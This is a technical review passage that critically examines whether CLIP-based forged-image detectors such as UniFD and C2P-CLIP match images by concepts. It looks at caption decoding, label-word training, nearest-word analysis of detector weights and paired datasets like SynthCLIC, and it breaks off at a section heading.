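A difference in word frequency between real and forged images is weak evidence, even though it draws on many captions and the labels, because some difference is almost guaranteed if the detector works. Let δ be the average image feature of the forged images minus that of the real ones. The average detection features then differ by wᵢδᵢ in coordinate i, and these differences add up to the gap between the average logits. If the detector gives forged images higher scores on average, this gap is above zero, so the two groups' average detection features must differ. Any decoder that responds to the difference will write some words more often for one group.

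This would be true whatever caused δ. Even if a detector relied only on JPEG compression, "women" might well appear more often in one group, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the detector matches images by their similarity to the concept of women.

*Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) compared images from several generators with random text features that carried no semantic information. The average cosine similarities still helped to distinguish forged from real images. A direction in CLIP's space can evidently separate the two groups without representing any concept that distinguishes them, even if a word is attached to the direction afterwards.

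Another possible cause is that the real and forged images differ in what they depict. Willi and colleagues note that the ProGAN training images cover 20 subjects from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. Tan and colleagues used only the horses, chairs, cats and cars for their detector. The real and forged images are balanced across these broad categories, but their details may differ. For example, if real photographs of horses showed riders more often than ProGAN's horse images do, the image features would reflect the difference, and multiplying by the weights would carry it into the detection features.

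Dataset content could influence which stock sentence ClipCap produces without a word like "rider" appearing in the caption. The cluster captions for cats and bedrooms mention women and clutter, so the words evidently don't name the subject directly. The StyleGAN cats are a particularly weak test because the ProGAN images also include cats. Some similarity between their captions would be unsurprising even if the detector had learned nothing general about forgeries.

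To avoid semantic biases when training their own CLIP detector, Cozzolino and colleagues collected real images with captions and generated a forged image from each caption. This pairing helped when they had very few images, such as ten pairs. Counting the decoded words on pairs like these would reduce the influence of content, though a forged image may still differ in content from the real image with the same caption.

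The comparison between datasets is also too weak to support the claim about matching. For a concept to help UniFD on StyleGAN images, it has to be associated with the same class, forged or real, as in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "room" appears in 30% of the captions for forged ProGAN images and 20% of those for real ones, but in 35% of the captions for forged StyleGAN bedrooms and 45% of those for real ones. The word meets Tan and colleagues' requirements because its frequency differs between forged and real images in the training set and it also appears in the test set, but a detector that relied on it would do worse than chance on the bedrooms. They don't report testing whether the differences are in the same direction across all the words.

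Some overlap between the lists is expected in any case. If ClipCap keeps reusing a small set of sentences, words like "picture", "room" and "woman" will be among the 15 most frequent for almost any dataset. The 18 cluster captions show this tendency, with "picture" in seven and "woman" in six.

### Why no caption mentioned forgery

The claim that CLIP has no notion of real and fake rests partly on the absence of such words from the captions. But captions of plain image features, such as "A green car parked in a parking lot", don't mention forgery either, even though UniFD's accuracy shows that those features contain evidence of it. ClipCap presumably leaves that evidence out because its training captions didn't teach it to describe forgery.

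In *SAFE*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with faces. They used ClipCap to caption authentic and manipulated face images, and the captions of the two groups meant almost the same thing. In a t-SNE plot, the two groups' captions were mixed together. One forged face got the caption "A woman with a surprised look on her face", which could equally describe an untouched photograph.

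Yao and colleagues object that the descriptions in Tan and colleagues' work are not closely tied to the forged images, which limits how much the descriptions can explain. They also consider the approach poorly suited to face forgeries. Their own test used ordinary image captions without multiplying anything by a detector's weights, so it doesn't repeat the decoding experiment, but it confirms that a captioner can omit the difference a detector is meant to find.

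Yao and colleagues still used ClipCap, but as a source of training text. They added phrases to its captions, describing a forged face as a computer-generated image with artifacts along the facial contours and an authentic one as "a genuine snapshot". Training with these longer captions gave an average AUROC of 0.959 on four sets of face videos, compared with 0.949 with ClipCap's own captions. The added phrases came from the labels and from general knowledge about deepfakes, so they reflect what the researchers wanted the detector to learn and were not decoded from it.

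### What the experiment still supports

Multiplying UniFD's image features by its weights changes the features enough that ClipCap no longer names the subject of the picture. This is weak evidence that the weights do more than emphasise whatever object is in the picture, since otherwise we might have expected the caption to say even more about the cat. The evidence is weak because a random set of weights might have had the same effect.

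The word counts show that ClipCap responds to some difference between the detection features of real and forged images. Concept matching could explain this difference, but so could compression, image size, photographic style or traces of the generator. Tan and colleagues may still be right about the mechanism, but the experiment doesn't favour their explanation over the alternatives.

Part of the difficulty is that "matching similar concepts" has no precise meaning in the paper. In a sense, every linear detector matches images with something, because w·v is large when v points in the direction of w. The hypothesis is interesting only if w lies close to directions that stand for nameable concepts and those concepts account for the scores. Both conditions can be tested without captioning the detection feature, for example by comparing w with the vectors of words.

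### Other evidence about concepts

Several later papers reach different conclusions about how semantic content affects detection with CLIP. The most favourable to Tan and colleagues is *Semantic Discrepancy-aware Detector for Image Forgery Identification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which compares the features of real and forged images in different object categories, using both CNN-Spot and the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The difference between real and forged images was consistent across categories in CNN-Spot's features but varied in CLIP's. Wang, Yu and colleagues infer that different semantic concepts may lead a model to different traces of forgery.

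If they are right, what an image shows affects how its forgery appears in CLIP's space. UniFD applies the same w to every image. If forged and real cats differ by δ_cat, and forged and real cars by δ_car, the average gap between the detector's scores for forged and real images is w·δ_cat for cats and w·δ_car for cars, so it may work better on one than the other. Content can therefore affect detection even if the detector doesn't recognise a forged cat by its resemblance to a concept it learned from ProGAN.

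*Leveraging Failed Samples* (2025) reports evidence that CLIP features don't match images by subject. Its method labels an image by its nearest neighbours among CLIP features, without any training. The nearest neighbours of a forged image of an astronaut were forged images of unrelated things, such as a bus or a giraffe, rather than real images with similar content. The paper interprets this as a universal signature of forgery that doesn't depend on what the image shows.

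That result may not apply to UniFD, because *Leveraging Failed Samples* uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, and its experiments suggest that features from too deep in the network make forged and real images harder to separate. The final vector v, which UniFD uses, may be organised more by content. A few example neighbours are also weak evidence for a universal signature. "Similar concepts" in Tan and colleagues' sense need not mean similar subjects, since they concluded that the cat plays no part in the detection feature.

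*NS-Net* goes further and starts from the hypothesis that semantic information in CLIP's features harms detection, so its detector projects that information out. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the view that a detector works by matching concepts, at least if the concepts are the kind that text prompts describe. Both views could be partly right if UniFD used content but would have detected forgeries better without it.

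Real and AI-generated images already separate in CLIP's embedding space before anyone trains a classifier, and researchers were still looking for an explanation in August 2026. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) therefore studies the geometry of the features without using a detector. Willi and colleagues also note that earlier t-SNE plots of CLIP's plain features showed the two groups apart. A similar separation in a plot of detection features would be unsurprising, and it wouldn't be evidence that matching concepts caused it.

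## Does training a detector on label words confirm that it matches concepts?

Tan and colleagues reasoned that if UniFD detects forgeries by matching concepts, giving CLIP's image encoder an explicit concept for each class should improve detection. They built C2P-CLIP (Category Common Prompt CLIP) on this idea, and it was much more accurate than UniFD. But it did almost as well when the label words were the names of two politicians, and detectors trained without any text have come close to its accuracy. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how UniFD works.

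### Training with a shared word

ClipCap generates a caption for every training image from the ordinary image feature. Tan and colleagues then add "Camera" to the caption of each real image and "Deepfake" to the caption of each forged one. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns each extended caption into a vector u.

The image encoder's original weights also stay frozen, but training adds small corrections to them using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. This number, called the rank, is six in C2P-CLIP. Each weight matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, so training adjusts 12,288 numbers per matrix instead of about a million. LoRA changes three matrices in each of the encoder's 24 layers, which makes about 885,000 trained numbers, compared with 769 in UniFD.

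The loss has two parts:

L = L_contrastive + 8 · L_classification

The contrastive part is CLIP's loss applied to the extended captions and averaged over its two directions (the published formula leaves out τ). The classification part is the cross-entropy loss of a linear layer on v, which uses only the labels "real" and "forged". Training makes one pass through the data in batches of 128.

At test time, the detector consists of the image encoder and the linear layer. It needs no captions, label words or text encoder, and it is no larger than UniFD because BA can be added to W after training.

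### Accuracy

Tan and colleagues tested two pairs of label words on the 19 sets of images used for UniFD and on GenImage. They trained on ProGAN images for the 19 sets and on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, for GenImage.

| Detector | Mean accuracy on 19 sets (%) | Mean accuracy on GenImage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 81.38 | 88.8 |
| C2P-CLIP, "Camera" and "Deepfake" | 93.79 | 95.8 |
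| C2P-CLIP, "Biden" and "Trump" | 93.00 | 94.7 |

These figures come from the paper's tables; its prose swaps the two results for the 19 sets.

The size of the gain on GenImage depends heavily on who trained the baseline. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* also retrained UniFD on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, but reports 71.92%, while Tan and colleagues report 88.8%. This 17-point difference is more than twice the gain from C2P-CLIP.

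C2P-CLIP also did much worse on newer forgeries. In *DeeCLIP*, Keita, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own detector of the same name, which adds LoRA to CLIP without using text. With both detectors trained on ProGAN, C2P-CLIP's mean accuracy on two sets of real photographs and ten of forged images was 55.13%, against 78.99% for DeeCLIP. It labelled more than 99% of the real photographs correctly, but only 15.10% of the images from ControlNet, a diffusion method, and 7.17% of those from StyleGAN-XL. This looks like the sink-class problem that Ojha and colleagues found in CNN-Spot, which classified unfamiliar forgeries as real. An encoder that had learned a general concept of a deepfake should have done better, although C2P-CLIP did beat DeeCLIP on some sets, including Stable Diffusion 3.

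Lightly blurring the images in the 19 test sets cut C2P-CLIP's accuracy to 55.37%, while DeeCLIP still reached 86.38%. The two were about equal under mild JPEG compression, and C2P-CLIP was better under stronger compression.

### Why almost any pair of words could work

The contrastive loss rewards the encoder for separating the two classes whatever the label words mean. The following argument is this reference's own, and it simplifies by assuming that a label word adds a fixed vector to the vector of any caption. Call this vector r for the real class and f for the forged class, and write sᵢ for the vector of caption i without its label word. For a real image i with feature vᵢ and a forged image j, the similarity of vᵢ to its own caption exceeds its similarity to the other caption by

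vᵢ·(sᵢ − sⱼ) + vᵢ·(r − f)

Training can increase this margin by moving the features of real images along r − f and those of forged images the opposite way. The direction r − f then separates the classes. This only requires the two words to have different vectors, as "Biden" and "Trump" do.

In a batch of 64 real and 64 forged images, the label words can lower the contrastive loss by at most log 2, or 0.69, per image. An encoder that can't match images with captions gives each caption a probability of 1/128, so its loss per image is log 128, or 4.85. An encoder that recognises only the class can rule out 64 captions, which lowers the loss to log 64, or 4.16. A two-class classifier's loss falls by the same amount when it goes from random guessing to certainty. In effect, the label words add a second copy of the real-or-forged task to the contrastive loss, when the classification loss already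 contains that task with eight times the weight.

The rest of the contrastive loss rewards matching each image with its ordinary caption. This might help the encoder retain what CLIP had learned about image content while it adapts to ProGAN. If so, the captions could improve detection even without label words. Tan and colleagues don't report a run with plain captions, so we can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the label words.

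### What the politicians' names show

Tan and colleagues take the similar results for the two pairs to mean that their method doesn't rely on specific prompts. This fits their idea of injecting concepts if a "concept" is just any direction that training has tied to a class. "Trump" would then work because it appears in every caption of a forged image and in no other caption.

However, this reading gives up most of what was interesting in the original claim, that UniFD's classifier matches concepts CLIP already had. The results with names show that training can create a useful direction from an arbitrary label. UniFD wasn't trained this way, so we can't infer from these results which directions its weights use or whether those directions correspond to any words. Tan and colleagues also chose the labels "Deepfake" and "Camera" by hand rather than taking them from the decoded captions, and neither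 word appears in the captions of the 18 cluster centres.

Accuracy also differs more on individual sets than on average. On images from a guided diffusion model, the names gave 77.80% and "Camera" and "Deepfake" gave 69.10%. On CycleGAN, the names gave 90.69% and the other pair gave 97.31%. Much of this difference comes from the threshold rather than the words. On the guided diffusion images, average precision was slightly higher for "Camera" and "Deepfake" (0.941 against 0.922), even though accuracy was lower. The paper also mentions only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs with the same words.

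A better test of meaning would be to swap the words, using "Deepfake" for real images and "Camera" for forged ones. The swap should reduce accuracy if the meanings CLIP has learned for these words help detection, and make no difference if the words are only labels.

### Detectors trained without text

UniFD is a poor baseline for judging the effect of the label words because its encoder is frozen. C2P-CLIP adds LoRA, captions, label words and a contrastive loss, and any of these could have produced its 12.41-point gain over UniFD. The relevant baseline is a detector trained with LoRA and the classification loss alone, which Tan and colleagues don't report.

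Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, come close to providing this comparison. They trained the same version of CLIP on ProGAN images with LoRA and no text encoder, and tested it on the same 19 sets. Across five LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, accuracy ranged from 91.06% to 93.53%. Retraining all the encoder's weights gave 86.22%, and a linear layer on the frozen encoder gave 81.02%. Their own method, which adjusts only a small part of each weight matrix, reached 95.19%, also without text.

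The training data differ, though. Yan and colleagues used all 20 ProGAN categories and Tan and colleagues only four, so the larger variety of images may have made up for the missing text. Keita and colleagues used the same four categories as Tan and colleagues, and got a lower figure:

| Detector | ProGAN categories | Text in training | Mean accuracy on 19 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2P-CLIP, rank 6 | 4 | Yes | 93.79 |
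| LoRA alone, rank 4 | 20 | No | 93.53 |
| DeeCLIP, rank 16 | 4 | No | 89.00 |
| DeeCLIP, frozen encoder | 4 | No | 84.53 |

DeeCLIP isn't a clean control either, because it combines features from 12 layers of CLIP and has an additional loss that pulls images of the same class together. Taken at face value, the comparisons suggest that text contributes between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Most of the improvement over UniFD probably comes from adapting the encoder rather than from text.

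Ojha and colleagues lost accuracy when they retrained all of CLIP's encoder without LoRA's limits on how far the weights can change. Yan and colleagues argue that full retraining damages CLIP's original features. They counted how many independent directions the features effectively occupy and found 479 for the frozen encoder, 304 after LoRA and 238 after full retraining.

### Labels made of meaningless letters

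Other researchers have removed the meaning of the labels altogether. Wu, Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizable Synthetic Image Detection via Language-guided Contrastive Learning*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 800,000 photographs and paintings, half of them forged. Each image was labelled "Real Photo", "Real Painting", "Synthetic Photo" or "Synthetic Painting". Mean accuracy on five test sets was 95.12% with these labels and 95.11% with "A B", "A C", "D B" and "D C" in their place. The meaning of the labels therefore didn't help in this experiment, though training with text labels helped a great deal, since an ordinary classifier with the same four classes reached only 80.74%.

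Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of words doesn't matter as long as the labels keep their relationships, such as the "A" shared by both real classes. As evidence, they cite hyphenated labels such as "Real-Photo", which lowered accuracy to 89.00%. They say the hyphens break the connection between labels. This explanation is doubtful because CLIP's standard tokeniser splits "Real-Photo" at the hyphen, so if they used that tokeniser, the labels still shared the same words. The drop might instead reflect variation between training runs.

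Their text encoder was also trainable, so training could give "A" whatever vector was most useful. C2P-CLIP freezes the text encoder, so "Trump" keeps its original CLIP vector. The politicians' names are therefore a stricter test of whether meaning matters, even though single letters look more arbitrary.

The *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck* study tested random text with CLIP entirely frozen. Its detector, InfoFD, takes the output of the twelfth of the image encoder's 24 layers and compresses it to 64 numbers. During training, one loss pulls the average compressed vector of each class towards a target made from text, and another trains the classifier. The two targets are perpendicular to each other. No text is needed at test time. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, InfoFD had these accuracies on GenImage, averaged over three runs:

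| Text used for the targets | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the class labels | 93.50 | 2.53 |
| A prompt for each image | 94.38 | 1.59 |
| Random characters | 95.52 | 0.72 |
| "An image of real" or "An image of fake" | 96.53 | 0.30 |
| Running average of the image prompts in each class | 97.82 | 0.15 |

Random characters scored two points higher than no text, but that difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the runs without text. According to the paper's prose, random characters beat both kinds of meaningful prompt, but in its table they are a point behind the fixed sentences. Meaning may have helped the fixed sentences a little. The individual image prompts were the most meaningful and did worst of the four, however, so some texts may simply be steadier targets.

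The study attributes the usefulness of random text to the similarity differences mentioned earlier. The average vector of 1,000 random strings was closer to forged images than to real ones, and this bias was strongest at the twelfth layer. It almost vanished in the layers after that and was still small at the last one, so it probably explains little about UniFD or C2P-CLIP, which both use the encoder's final output.

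The study also averaged the vectors of real images' captions and, separately, those of forged images' prompts. Unexpectedly, forged images were slightly closer to the caption average than to the prompt average.

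## Which words lie closest to a detector's weights?

The words closest to a detector's weights in CLIP's shared space are only weak matches, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could produce most of them in a search of tens of thousands of words. Some of the words still sound apt, such as "blurry" for a detector trained on Glide images.

If Tan and colleagues are right that UniFD matches concepts, its weight vector w should point in roughly the same direction as the text vectors of some of those concepts. In *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Gaintseva, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for detectors trained on eleven sets of forged images. They didn't need a captioning model because w has as many numbers as CLIP's text vectors.

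### Reading the weights as a caption

The method uses logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear detector, but leaves out the constant b. If the image feature v has length 1, the logit is then

w·v = |w| cos(w, v)

so the detector ranks images by their similarity to w, much as CLIP ranks images by their similarity to a sentence. Averaged over pairs of training and test generators, accuracy was 78.31% without b and 78.33% with it.

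Gaintseva and colleagues then compute the cosine similarity between w and the text vector of every token in a vocabulary, and list the five closest tokens. Moving an image feature towards one of these tokens raises the detector's score. The tables omit the tokens closest to −w, which would describe what the detector treats as real.

The paper doesn't say which of its two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14, produced the word lists. The accuracy of 78.3% matches the figure for ViT-L/14 (ViT-B/16 reached about 72%), and the 768 features match the size of ViT-L/14's shared space. The paper describes the vocabulary only as tokens, but fragments such as "orthodon" suggest that it is CLIP's own list of about 49,400 tokens.

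The appendix describes averaging the output of CLIP's last layer to get the 768 numbers, but CLIP's own image vector comes from a single position in that layer, the class token. If the features were averages over all positions, CLIP's training never aligned them directly with text, which could undermine the comparison.

### The residual vector

Gaintseva and colleagues also describe the dataset without training a detector. They average the features of the forged images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector a. The real images give a vector r in the same way. The residual vector is

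resid = a − r

For a word with text vector t, the product t·resid equals t·a − t·r. A word is therefore close to the residual vector if it resembles the average forged image more than the average real one.

The residual vector and w often point in similar directions, and the mathematics of logistic regression explains why (the derivation is this reference's own). With the usual penalty on large weights, training ends at

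w = C Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)vᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a forged image and 0 for a real one, pᵢ is the detector's probability that image i is forged, and C controls how weak the penalty is. If C is very small, every pᵢ stays near 0.5. With equal numbers of forged and real images, w then points along the difference between their averages, which is the residual vector apart from the scaling. With a larger C, images that the detector classifies confidently almost drop out of the sum, because yᵢ − pᵢ is near zero for them. The difficult images then determine w.

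A detector that uses only an image's similarity to the residual vector had a mean accuracy of 75.39%, about three points below the full regression. So many of these detectors use something close to the average difference between the two sets of training images, whatever caused it.

### What the word lists contain

| Training generator | Some of the five closest words, with cosine similarity to w |
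|---|---|
| Glide | blurred 0.13, blurry 0.12, blur 0.08 |
| Kandinsky (a diffusion model) | uv 0.12, fluor 0.11, renders 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | gouache 0.08, bild 0.08, vscocam 0.07 |
| BigGAN | instaweather 0.19, stamatic 0.17, png 0.17 |
| CycleGAN | manatee 0.14, deeplearning 0.13, generative 0.11 |
| ProGAN | piccollage 0.14, manatee 0.12, generative 0.10 |
| StarGAN | schwarzenegger 0.14, oprah 0.13, zlatan 0.13 |

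"Blurry" is plausible for Glide, which makes a small image and then enlarges it. However, the five words closest to Glide's residual vector include "meto", "bild" and "aku" but none of the blur words, even though the paper describes the two kinds of list as very similar.

Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that "deeplearning" and "generative" appear because CLIP's training data included GAN images with such captions. If so, CLIP learned something about AI-generated images as a category, which would count against Tan and colleagues' view that it doesn't represent the concepts of real and fake. But it is easy to accept the words that make sense and ignore others, such as "manatee", which is closer to the CycleGAN weights than "deeplearning" or "generative" but isn't a plausible description of what the detector detects.

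Some words also recur for unrelated generators. The photo app name "instaweather" or "instaweatherpro" is among the closest words for five of the eleven detectors. The detectors may share a component that these words describe, or the words may have unusual text vectors that lie fairly close to many directions.

The celebrity names "Schwarzenegger", "oprah" and "zlatan" in the StarGAN list reveal a problem with the data. Gaintseva and colleagues attribute "Schwarzenegger" to the training images, which are all faces. That explanation is incomplete, because the real images are faces too. The two averages, a and r, both have length 1, so (a − r)·(a + r) = 0 and the residual vector is exactly perpendicular to their sum. Their shared resemblance to faces therefore largely cancels out.

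This leaves the difference between the average forged face and the average real one. In a dataset of only faces, that difference is mostly in how the faces look, and the closest words can easily be people's names. A detector that uses this difference has learned something about the people in its training set, and we have no reason to expect it to work on landscapes.

### Phrases instead of words

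Gaintseva and colleagues repeated the search with phrases about image properties, which other researchers had generated with ChatGPT, and found closer matches. "Fast-paced race car blur" had a cosine similarity of 0.181 to the Glide weights and 0.178 to Glide's residual vector, so the blur appears in both lists this time. For ProGAN, phrases about digital collage and double exposure reached about 0.24.

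The paper concludes that GANs tend to produce detailed fantastic illustrations, while diffusion models tend to produce photorealistic scenes. Its table doesn't fit this well, because the closest phrases for Kandinsky, a diffusion model, begin with "Detailed illustration of", and the top one reaches 0.242.

The real images that the detectors most confidently labelled real mostly had low resolution, while those they most confidently mislabelled as forged had high resolution. "Detailed" may therefore partly describe image size, which differed between the real and forged images.

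### How close would chance get?

These calculations are this reference's own. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random direction averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A similarity of 0.13 is 3.6 standard deviations above zero, which would rarely occur by chance for a word chosen in advance. But the method picks the closest matches from about 49,400 words. If their vectors were independent random directions, the largest similarity would typically be near 0.15 and the fifth largest near 0.13. In 512 dimensions, the largest would be near 0.18.

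The highest similarities for single words range from about 0.08 to 0.19 across the eleven detectors, and only BigGAN's is clearly above 0.15. The results are better for phrases. Because there are only 3,498 phrases, the largest similarity expected by chance is about 0.13. The top phrases for Kandinsky and ProGAN are far above this, but the top phrase for Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 0.128, is roughly at the chance level.

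But real word vectors aren't independent. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), pairs of concept vectors from another version of CLIP had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. If the same were true here, every word vector would share a component of length √0.69, or 0.83, leaving a length of about 0.56 for what differs between words. The largest similarity to a random direction would then typically be about 0.08, though it could easily be 0.03 higher or lower. Near-duplicates such as "blur" and "blurry" reduce this largest similarity further, because they add few new directions to the search. The match with "blurred" looks better against this lower baseline.

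The detector's weight vector w is a weighted sum of image features, and CLIP's training linked variation in these features to words. Even a detector trained on meaningless labels might therefore have weights closer to some word than a random direction would be.

These effects work in opposite directions, so the baseline has to be measured. One could shuffle the labels "real" and "forged" among the training images many times, each time training the same regression and recording the closest words. A word would deserve attention only if its similarity to the actual w exceeded the largest similarities from the shuffled runs. Gaintseva and colleagues don't report such a test.

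Other work on CLIP uses comparable controls. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) measures how well changes between matched images align with a concept direction, then repeats the measurement with random image pairs and excludes results indistinguishable from this baseline. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, warn that noise can also produce components that seem interpretable. They rotate every image vector independently at random and check whether the original vectors have more structure than the rotated ones. Photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, passed this test, but images of pure noise did not.

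Two adjustments would also make the word lists easier to interpret. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) subtracts the average text vector from every concept vector, which removes the component that all words share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) assigns no label if the best similarity is below a threshold. By contrast, Gaintseva and colleagues' method always returns five words, just as ClipCap always returns a sentence.

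Even a word that matches w well above chance describes only a small part of it. The square of the cosine similarity is the share of w's squared length that lies along the word's vector. That share is 1.7% for "blurred" and about 6% for the best-matching phrase in the tables.

The list may also change when the detector is retrained. Willi and colleagues trained their linear detector with five random seeds and found an average similarity of 0.989 between the resulting directions. But their measure gives more weight to directions along which image features vary a lot, so two detectors could score images almost identically and still differ in the other directions. Those directions count fully when ordinary cosine similarity is used to compare a detector with a word. When they split the detector into eight components, the average similarity of individual components between runs was only 0.289,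 too unstable for naming each one to be useful.

### Do nameable weights transfer badly?

The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 transferred best to other generators, and the word closest to its weights had a similarity of 0.08. Detectors trained on BigGAN and DALL-E mini transferred much worse, and their closest words had similarities of 0.19 and 0.15. Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that the weights of a detector that generalises shouldn't be too similar to any vector with a distinct meaning. They recommend choosing training images so that no understandable word lies close to the residual vector.

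Stable Diffusion's residual vector fits the pattern. Its closest word reached 0.15, and a detector based on it was about 10% less accurate than the full regression.

The advice is sensible when a word reveals an accident of the dataset, as "schwarzenegger" does, but it has little support as a general rule. There are only eleven detectors, and many of the similarities are in the range that chance might produce. The variety of the training images could also explain both results. The Stable Diffusion images came from diverse web captions, whereas StarGAN's were all faces, and a narrow dataset could make the weights easier to match to a word and less useful on other images.

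### Removing coordinates and attention heads

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to improve transfer by discarding parts of CLIP's features. They chose two generators, trained on one and tested on the other, and removed the coordinate whose removal raised accuracy most. They repeated this until few coordinates were left, then did the same with the generators swapped. Accuracy on these two generators kept rising until more than 90% of the coordinates were gone.

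On generators outside the search, the gain was usually one to three points. In one run that searched on ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, mean accuracy on the other generators rose from 77.74% to 79.69%. One subset of 47 coordinates outperformed all 768. Much of what a full-length w uses may therefore be specific to its training generator, and the closest words may partly describe those generator-specific features. Searching for words in the smaller space would require a new baseline, because the best of 49,400 random directions in 47 dimensions has a similarity above 0.5.

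Selecting attention heads was less reliable. An attention head is a component of CLIP's image encoder that gathers information from different parts of the image. A detector using only the three best heads beat one using the full features in nine of ten runs with ViT-B/16, but in only one of six with ViT-L/14.

The paper describes three of the selected heads by their closest phrases, including "Generated image" for one. That phrase has a similarity of 0.069, about half of what the best of 3,498 independent phrases would reach by chance, so the match is weak evidence of what the head does.

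### Text labels for attention heads

The phrases and the idea of labelling heads come from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023). CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers, and each attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. CLIP's final projection maps each of these contributions into the space shared by images and text, where one can compare it with text.

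Their algorithm, TextSpan, labels a head by how its contribution varies across many images:

1. It computes the product of each phrase's vector with the head's contribution for every image.
2. It selects the phrase whose products vary most from image to image.
3. It removes that phrase's direction from the head's contributions and from all the other phrase vectors.
4. It repeats the process until it has enough phrases.

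Because of the removal step, each new phrase has to account for variation that the earlier ones missed. A list of nearest words has no such requirement, so "blurred", "blurry" and "blur" can take up three of its five places.

Some heads in ViT-L/14 were quite specialised. The top phrases for one were places such as Arizona and Rio de Janeiro, and for another, shapes such as an oval and an isosceles triangle. Replacing each head's contribution in the last four layers with its projection onto 60 phrases, and everything else with its average, lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Random vectors did worse than the phrases at every list size, and the detector word lists lack this kind of control.

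Gandelsman and colleagues also tested the labels by using them to choose which heads to alter. In the Waterbirds dataset, models tend to misclassify water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. Replacing the contribution of each location-labelled head with its average raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain didn't depend on the labels.

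Many heads have no clear label. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads with at least three phrases that matched the head's assigned property. It was 45.3% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the version most of these detectors use, and 56.2% for the same architecture trained on another dataset.

The decomposition would also split up the score of a linear detector on v. If head k contributes cₖ to the image vector, it contributes w·cₖ to the logit, apart from the scaling of v. This would show whether the score depends on heads labelled with textures or with places, which would be more informative than labelling w as a whole if the relevant heads have reliable labels.

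### Naming directions in CLIP's own weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to compute them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) avoids this by analysing CLIP's weights without any images. Each attention head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The paper's method, SITH, uses singular value decomposition to break this matrix into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction that the head reads from, an output direction that it writes to, and a number for the strength of the connection between them. SITH then projects the output directions into the shared space and describes them in words.

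Listing the closest words often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions. For example, if a direction stands for a red apple and the vocabulary has no such phrase, the list may contain only "apple" or only "red". SITH instead builds a weighted sum of several concepts. At each step it adds a concept that resembles the part of the direction not yet explained, favoring concepts related to those already chosen. It described one direction as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases.

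The bonus makes the descriptions easier to read, but a coherent list can still be incomplete. Gentile and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the weighted sum reproduces the original direction. Lists of the closest words were coherent but reproduced the directions poorly, and longer lists barely helped. Even with 50 concepts, no method reproduced every direction perfectly. They attribute this to information that words can't express.

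On Waterbirds, removing the directions that SITH associated with backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1%. SITH describes CLIP, but the same kind of weighted sum could describe a detector's weights, w. Unlike a list of the five closest words, it would show how much of w the chosen words reproduce.

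## Which photographic qualities rise and fall with a detector's score?

Willi and colleagues scored images on 168 named photographic qualities and checked which scores rose and fell with the detector's logit. Lists of nearest words, by contrast, describe a detector's weights without using any images. For a detector trained on recent diffusion images, forgery scores tended to be higher for cleanly framed pictures and lower for pictures that looked like instant film. The results were almost identical when the detector was refitted on the same data, but they had nothing in common with the results from an older dataset.

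### SynthCLIC

Differences in content between real and forged images could distort both this comparison and the counts of decoded words. Willi and colleagues therefore built a paired dataset, SynthCLIC, from 2,163 photographs used in an image compression competition, some taken by professionals and others with mobile phones. Google's Gemini model described each photograph, and four generators (Imagen 3, Flux Dev, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) each made an image from the description, giving 8,652 forged images in total. Each photograph is kept in the same part of the data as its four counterparts, so the detector is never tested on a scene it saw in training.

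They had already extended an older paired dataset, SynthBuster, with images from the same four generators. SynthBuster+, the extended version, covers 13 generators, but its 1,000 real photographs are mostly outdoor and street scenes, and many are too bright. A detector could recognise real photographs by their brightness. Detectors trained and tested on SynthBuster+ reached an average precision (AP) of 0.99, against 0.92 for SynthCLIC, and some of that difference may come from these biases.

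Pairing controls the subject of a picture better than its style. Gemini might describe a photograph as a market stall at dusk without mentioning that it is grainy and slightly tilted, and the generator would make a market stall in its default style. If the forged images in SynthCLIC look more polished than the photographs, this may be partly because the descriptions didn't specify a rougher look.

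### Building a cue from two opposite prompts

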